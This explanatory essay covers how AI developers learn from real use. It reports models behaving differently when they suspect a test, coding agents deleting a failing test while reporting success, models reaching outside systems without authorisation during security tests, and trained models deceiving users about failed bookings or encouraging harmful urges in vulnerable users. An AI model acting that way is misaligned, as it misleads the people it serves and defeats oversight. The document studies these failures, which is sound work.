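People who set out to defeat a model's safeguards also outnumber any red team, and they share what they find. Shen and colleagues, in *Do Anything Now* (2024), collected 1,405 *jailbreaks*, prompts intended to make a model ignore its rules, that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Twenty-eight accounts refined their prompts over more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the researchers tried them with questions the models were supposed to refuse. One of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The public had found a serious weakness, but people who wanted to exploit it could read the prompts as easily as the developers who could fix it.

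Each language needs its own tests. If a developer divides 100,000 test conversations equally among 100 languages, it has 1,000 in each. Finding no failures in those 1,000 shows only that the failure rate in that language is probably below 3 in 1,000. Testers can run more tests in languages where they expect trouble, but they also need people who know the slang, the local medicines and the ways speakers hint at distress. Users already know these things. They also mix languages, misspell words and leave out facts that a professional tester would include.

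Long conversations create a similar problem. If a user could say ten significantly different things at each turn, a conversation of ten turns could take 10 billion courses. Testers can try only a few of these, and most tests are much shorter than the conversations of someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Once developers know about this kind of fault, they can write long test conversations to look for it.

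### Models that suspect a test

Ordinary users also give a model less reason than testers do to treat their requests as a test. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

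An informal experiment suggests that this can happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start identified the task as part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

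OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined behaved less safely in the evaluation than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a substantial one. A false description moved the results the opposite way from a true one. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real work.

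Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 contained little about whether this awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%.

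The replay method avoids much of this problem by using genuine requests. In OpenAI's study, models suspected a test about as often during the replay as they did in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. Even in real use they sometimes suspected a test, so observing the public does not fully show a developer how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

### When nobody recognises a failure

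A developer can fix only the failures that it recognises. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure happens 1,000 times a day. If one affected user in ten notices it, and one in a hundred of those reports it, the company receives one report a day, which it has to pick out from everything else that users send. If it takes two weeks to see the pattern and fix the fault, the failure will have happened about 14,000 times. That may be acceptable when a chatbot recommends films that don't exist, but not when it gives the wrong dose of a child's medicine.

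Users are especially unlikely to notice a failure when the model tells them it succeeded. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests to a new format, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. The user would have learned of this only by checking the code or reading the agent's reasoning. Zhang's group found these cases in the session records, without needing users to complain.

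Developers can search their own records in the same way. OpenAI has used AI models to find past conversations in which a user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT might have caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. This kind of search can find failures that no one reported, but it will tend to miss those that leave the user content. For example, a user who enjoys being told that a bad business plan is brilliant may even press the thumbs-up button.

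Even a deliberate search can miss something serious. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out some relevant transcripts. When the company examined those, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic was running these tests itself and had complete records, yet it took at least seven months to recognise the earliest incident. A company that relies on the public to report failures is likely to miss many more.

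Slow harms are even harder to recognise because they can build up without any single reply being harmful. A person may gradually come to depend on a chatbot, or drift into a false belief over hundreds of friendly messages. As an invented example, suppose that one person in 1,000 becomes severely isolated each year without using a chatbot, and that using one raises this risk by 5%. Among a billion users, the chatbot would cause 50,000 extra cases a year, but nobody could tell which cases it had caused. Researchers would need to compare about 6.4 million users with as many non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

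A company with a billion users could run a comparison of that size between two versions of its model, which no laboratory could do. This is perhaps the best scientific argument for learning from a very large number of users. To get useful evidence, though, the company would have to follow people's lives for months and ask about more than whether they liked the answers.

Outsiders can do little to find what a company has overlooked. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, so often only the company that built a model has the most informative evidence about it. OpenAI has tried using public collections of chats as a substitute, but the people in those collections agreed to make their chats public, or at least knew that others might read them, and may not discuss the same things as other users.

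### Failures that developers must find first

Learning from users makes sense only if the world can tolerate the first few failures. If a service handles a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations has a 63% chance of happening on the first day. If that failure is giving someone workable help with a biological weapon, the company might discover it only after an attack, and correcting the model would not undo the damage.

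OpenAI accepts this in practice, since its pre-release tests cover the most serious dangers. Its 2022 account argued strongly for learning from use, but even then OpenAI said it analysed risks before deployment and started with a small number of users. Supporters and critics of learning from the public therefore disagree mostly about less extreme failures, and about which of them a developer must rule out before release.

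For the most serious dangers, testers can run tests that nobody could responsibly run with the public, such as putting the same dangerous request to a model thousands of times or removing its safeguards to find out what it can do. These tests need a secure environment. In all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the model had been told it was working in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected it to the real internet.

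## How do failures found by users get back into training, and can that go wrong?

A developer that learns of a failure still has to judge how serious it is, find the cause and change the model without creating a new fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a typical starting point. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet) to delete some data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without checking what the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran the code and complained that it had deleted all their data.

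### How the developer hears about a failure

A user who finds a failure can press ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, which takes a second but gives OpenAI no explanation. A written comment is more informative, but fewer people leave one. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, mostly people who had already sent feedback. It found that 76% had clicked a thumb, 63% had compared a regenerated response with the original, and 29% had written a comment. About 53% of those who used the thumbs did so in at least half of their visits, compared with 26% of those who wrote comments.

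The researchers concluded that the interface encourages simple, frequent ratings of performance and discourages collective input. Users cannot discuss their feedback with each other there or revise it later. If thirty pupils receive the same misleading answer, each can rate it, but they cannot submit a joint report. OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT, but people who had written comments seldom did so mainly to raise social or ethical concerns. Only 11% of them remembered hearing back from the company.

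The survey cannot show how many ChatGPT users give feedback, because the researchers sought out people who did. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before they tried ChatGPT. Only 29% of this engaged group had ever written a comment, so the share among the general public is probably lower.

In the Excel case, an automated search found the evidence in the conversation itself. OpenAI has AI models look for past conversations in which a user's mood worsened. According to Sheahan, a model then decides whether ChatGPT did something wrong, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Models also group similar cases to reveal patterns. In one conversation they found, ChatGPT kept promising to finish some work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

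OpenAI compared these ratings with the judgments of human experts, and its more capable models agreed with the experts more closely. It uses a decline in a user's mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and does not train ChatGPT to prevent such declines. Training a model to keep people cheerful could teach it to flatter them.

Some complaints reach a company through social media and the press. About a fifth of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had commented on ChatGPT on other platforms, most often X. Users there can compare examples and discover that they have the same problem, which they can't do through the feedback buttons. But funny or shocking failures get more publicity than mundane ones, such as a few missing rows in a spreadsheet.

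### Choosing a repair

Staff must then decide which failures to deal with first, based on how common they are and how much harm they do. A company's own categories may not reflect that harm. Although the user of the Excel macro had lost all their data, OpenAI classed the case as a minor violation of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, because ChatGPT should have asked a clarifying question.

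The fastest fix is to change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chat model receives before each conversation. For example, OpenAI could tell ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before writing code that deletes anything, and the change could take effect within hours. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts influence a model's responses less than further training does.

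A developer can also add a filter that blocks certain requests or responses. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT even though it had done worse than its predecessor on a test of forbidden sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users. A filter works best when the unwanted content is easy to recognise. It would do little for the Excel user, because many people who ask for a macro that deletes rows do want to delete rows.

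If an update introduced a fault, the developer can go back to the previous version. This *rollback* can take about a day. It also removes the update's improvements, and it cannot fix faults that the previous version also had.

Retraining with new examples or reward signals takes longer, often weeks or months. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that the company trained reward models on answers ChatGPT users had marked as untrue, along with other comparisons, and that this made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

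A new test that later models must pass is the slowest repair to take effect. It does nothing for people using the current model, but it can keep an old fault from returning unnoticed if a bad result can delay a release.

### Turning old failures into tests

By August 2025, OpenAI's models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard test of forbidden requests, so the test could no longer show whether a new model was safer. By then OpenAI had built a harder test, Production Benchmarks, from long conversations that resembled real use. The 2026 version concentrates on cases that existing models had handled badly. In October 2025, when OpenAI improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, it also created new sets of questions to test those responses. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use.

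Another test uses conversations in which users had pointed out factual errors, with identifying details removed, so a complaint from one user can help test later models. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model that OpenAI gave to free users, made roughly 30% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant.

Tests made from old failures are much less useful for predicting how often a new model will fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. A test made from prompts that had tripped up earlier models predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13 cases, about as well as chance. The replay method described in the previous section predicted it correctly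 in 12.

A likely reason is that a collection of old failures contains few of the situations in which only the new model fails. GPT-5.1, for example, had a new fault that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser to do arithmetic but presented this to the user as a search. The researchers believe that replaying conversations would have revealed the problem before release.

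Forecasts made by replay can still be badly wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, however, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which they expect to be able to reduce.

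Pre-release tests and trials with users can also give conflicting results. In August 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about self-harm. The model responded acceptably 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it was replacing, so the rate of unacceptable responses had tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with real users, released the model, and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the test may have exaggerated the risk. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, and an increase in something rare is easy to miss in a live experiment. OpenAI had already once trusted encouraging results from users over a warning from its own testers, and it had gone badly.

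### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes separately, combined the promising ones into a single model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change, including the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had looked beneficial on its own.

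The combined model generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

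OpenAI's measurements of the model were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving unacceptably, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

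OpenAI said that besides complimenting users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare harmful response could have reached many people in those few days.

OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a longer account that described the training and the ignored warning. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the human testers.

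Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified example shows how this can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose that training gives each response a total reward of

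*R* = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *T*,

where *P* is its score on the primary signal, *T* is its score for user approval, and *w* is the weight on approval, between 0 and 1. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid response scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Reward for the candid response | Reward for the flattering response |
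|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering response scores higher overall once *w* exceeds one third. The primary signal still rates the candid response two points higher, but its weight is too small to offset the other signal.

Similar arithmetic can explain why changes that look harmless separately may fail together. The candid response starts 2 points ahead of the flattering one. If each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.8, the candid response is still ahead by 1.2 when any one change is tested alone. With all three changes, the flattering response is ahead by 0.4.

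Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each response by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the response's reward and *β* is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model flatters users 20% of the time before training, and flattering responses earn a reward of 7.2 and candid ones 6.8, as in the last row of the table. Training with *β* = 1 would raise the rate of flattery to 27%, and *β* = 5 would raise it to 65%.

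In this idealised setting, flattery becomes more common exactly when the average value of *e*^(*βr*) is higher for flattering responses than for others. Because the exponential gives more weight to high rewards, a few flattering responses with exceptional scores can make flattery more common, even if flattering responses usually score lower than candid ones. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from increasing during training, though it would not remove sycophancy that the model already had.

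### An earlier warning from simulated users

The year before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when approval becomes the main goal of training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. Training then made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

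They used four settings:

- In conversations resembling therapy, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In a booking service, the tool for making reservations failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to report a successful booking, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.
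- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the disadvantages, and more users went ahead.
- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever views their questions implied, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had shown little of it beforehand in most settings. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

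Not all users would approve of being encouraged to take drugs, so in another version of the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to single them out when their backgrounds did not reveal that they were gullible.

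Two per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been 10 million people. An A/B test that averaged all users' ratings would show only that satisfaction had improved, because the people receiving dangerous advice would be satisfied too.

The safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Adding standard safety data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking service it replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage users. Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no change in the manipulative models, so a developer that adds a standard sycophancy test after an incident could still miss the worst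 cases.

The experiments have important limits. No real people took part, because repeatedly exposing users to such models would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the results show what can happen if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many do. They said their simulation of people considering a harmful act was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and user approval dominated the training, whereas at OpenAI it was one signal among many.

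OpenAI's incident supports only the milder part of the warning, that training on approval can push a widely used model towards flattery. OpenAI reported a general change in behaviour and did not say that the model had singled out vulnerable users. Williams and Carroll later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on replaying conversations.

### How much of the blame belongs to ratings?

Later studies complicate the idea that people simply teach models to flatter them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human judgments about pairs of responses. People preferred the response that agreed more with the user over the one that agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in a collection made by Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in a collection called Community Alignment. Some of this preference is reasonable, because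 people often favoured agreement when the user was right.

The results differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, people favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where they vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, people preferred the response that agreed less, by 2.3 points. Of the two, Chatbot Arena is more like ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, so a company that trains on its users' clicks may be using an unusually biased source.

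*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that models can become sycophantic well before preference training. The researchers studied three small open models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example conversations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Since developers choose the example conversations, the researchers argue that developers may be more responsible for sycophancy than the people who express preferences.

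This is good evidence about where everyday sycophancy comes from, but it does not rule out user ratings as a cause of the problem with the April update. The three models were not trained on ratings from people using a live chatbot. OpenAI's problem also appeared suddenly between two versions of a trained model, and an added reward could cause such a change even if most of the model's sycophancy was already there.

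Other parts of the update may also have contributed. OpenAI was trying to improve GPT-4o's personality, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows that training for warmth raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

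### Quick correction or bad measurement?

Supporters of learning from real use can point to how quickly OpenAI corrected the update. It recognised the fault three days after the rollout began, reduced it the same night and finished removing it about two days later. It also published an explanation that other developers could learn from.

The next step took a little over three months. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI measured sycophancy in responses to realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The improvement is large, but these are OpenAI's own figures, and it called the A/B results preliminary.

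The rollback removed the sudden increase in sycophancy, but an older, milder problem lasted until OpenAI retrained the model. According to the same OpenAI figures, the GPT-4o that people used until August was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. The April fault was also unusually easy to notice and undo, because it affected many people at once and a better version was ready to put back. A fault that developed gradually, affected only 2% of users and pleased them would be neither easy to notice nor easy to undo.

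Critics have the stronger case about measurement. OpenAI used user approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to launch. A model that had learned to win approval would likely do well in a trial that measured approval, so the trial could not reliably catch a problem caused by the reward. OpenAI's expert testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong, which was closer to the truth than the trial result.

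Yet users' feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the mistake, because people described problems that the average rating had hidden. A thumbs-down is a good reason for someone to read a conversation, but a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the response was good for the person who gave it. Training on millions of thumbs-ups can therefore teach a model to give responses that people like even when those responses aren't good for them.

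### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

A test of sycophancy has to separate flattery from justified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for this purpose and labeled each user's claim as, for example, false, disputed or impossible to verify. An AI judge rates the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and counts it as a failure only if it did not challenge a claim that needed correction. On 299 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 92% of the time.

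Other tests define the problem differently, and the choice greatly affects the result. Yang and colleagues gave three of them to the finished versions of their open models, with these sycophancy rates:

| What the test counts as sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 42.6% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Siding with an opinion the user has expressed | 91.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
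| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 74.5% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

These models are much smaller than those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so their rates are weak evidence about those chatbots. The results do show that a single sycophancy score can mislead, because SmolLM3 gave up correct answers less often than the other two models but sided with users' opinions almost as often.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than human advisers did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, so two friends who had quarrelled could each be told they were right.

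In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. A new side effect was that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

A developer that penalises flattery too heavily can make its model needlessly negative, and many tests would not reveal this. For example, the main score used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that challenged every claim, including true ones, would get a perfect result.

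## Who is harmed while failures are being found, and what do free users gain?

When a chatbot is released with a fault, people keep using it until the fault is repaired, which can take months. Most of them suffer little harm, but a few are ill, very young or in despair, and a reply that would only annoy someone else can seriously harm them. Some of the people harmed have never used the product. Free access also brings large benefits, including to people who could not pay for a tutor or a therapist.

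### How many people in distress use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimates in October 2025, and now has about 1.2 billion.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
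|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes the shares have not changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the weekly audience at more than 900 million in February, and *AI in Psychotherapy* multiplied the old share by that total to get 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. Such figures reflect the growth of ChatGPT's audience, not new measurements. One person can also show several of the signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

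To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs, had outside mental health experts review them, and searched real conversations with a system that flags possible cases. About 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that when something is this rare, a system that catches most real cases will also flag many people who are well.

Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. The system finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, which is about 300 people. It then reports 700 in a million, or 0.07%, when the true share is 0.05%, and more than two in five of its flags are wrong. The system could also report too few people, because some hide their state or express it in ways it misses. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), which compares people's conversations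 with their answers to a depression questionnaire, warns that language may predict symptoms too weakly to justify screening people from their chats.

### What the clinicians' revision achieved

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI revise the model by writing ideal responses, rating different models' responses and advising on the approach. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and guide people towards human help. It also expanded access to crisis lines and began passing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

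OpenAI reported the results in three ways:

| Subject | Fall in substandard responses in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Score on a hard automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the revised GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5, so the columns measure slightly different changes. The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive. They covered more than 1,800 responses, although any two experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated test applied OpenAI's own definitions of good behaviour, which had also guided the retraining, so the retrained model was likely to score well on it.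 A fall of 65% leaves about a third of the substandard responses, but OpenAI did not publish the underlying failure rate in real use, so their number is unknown.

Tests by outsiders support the claim that newer models respond better. In one, described by 404 Media, researchers posed as a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation and held conversations of 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. *Between Help and Harm* found that gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, handled crises significantly more safely than the earlier gpt-4o-mini. But five weeks after OpenAI announced its revision, eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025) reported that British psychologists had still received dangerous advice from the free version of ChatGPT. Later models can also do worse than earlier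 ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in simulated conversations about self-harm.

The safeguards around the model have had failures too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it was meant to review. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that the promised warnings had not reached parents. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) said that in the same week, the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the version for teenagers and found failures in five areas.

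### Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in August, a case covered in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The public knows these conversations mainly through the passages each side has chosen to cite.

Those passages show that Adam began by asking for help with schoolwork and later wrote about feeling numb and wanting to die. ChatGPT often urged him to contact a crisis line or someone he trusted. But it also kept discussing suicide with him and answered questions it should have refused, sometimes after he said he was asking for a story. He once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find so that someone would stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested that their conversation be the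 place where someone really saw him.

The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody intervened. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google, and later loosened the model's rules for conversations about suicide.

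OpenAI calls the death a tragedy and denies that ChatGPT caused it. In its November 2025 court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had got around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18, and that the family's excerpts lacked context.

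Both accounts of the conversations can be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give a terrible reply the next time. If the figures for flagged messages are right, the system had also detected the danger, and the failure came afterwards. More users would not have helped OpenAI find that kind of fault.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted online many of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which his mother took no part. In them, he says that people are spying on him and that his mother and a friend of hers tried to poison him. ChatGPT tells him he isn't crazy and treats the supposed poisoning as a betrayal.

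Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's delusions and turned them against his mother, and that OpenAI has withheld the full record of his chats. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, ChatGPT does suggest that he call emergency services about the suspected poisoning. The record shows ChatGPT agreeing with a dangerous delusion, but Soelberg had a long history of mental illness and trouble with alcohol, and the record doesn't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

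A few clinicians have seen similar cases. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that in one year a forensic psychiatrist in California assessed about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and judged that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes.

### Why a high count does not show the cause

The harm a chatbot does to its users' mental health is the number of users multiplied by the difference between their risk of a crisis with the chatbot and the risk they would have had without it. OpenAI's estimates count people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, but they don't measure what users' risk would have been without it.

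Among a billion people, many will be in crisis in any week, so OpenAI could have counted 1.2 million such users in a week even if ChatGPT had made no one worse. In a United States government survey in 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were similar, 11.2 million of them would have made one during a year, about nine times OpenAI's weekly count. A stable count would not show that ChatGPT is harmless, though. If it seriously worsened the state of 1% of the people counted, it would harm 12,000 a week without visibly changing the total.

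Distress may also lead people to seek out a chatbot. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults found that social chatbot use predicted later loneliness and that loneliness predicted later use (summarised in Moen, 2026, *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?*).

Hospital records provide evidence of harm that does not depend on AI companies. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings, according to PsyPost. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, or about one in 1,400. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard told Neuroscience News that many more cases had probably gone unrecorded. He also thought the increase over time was partly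 due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

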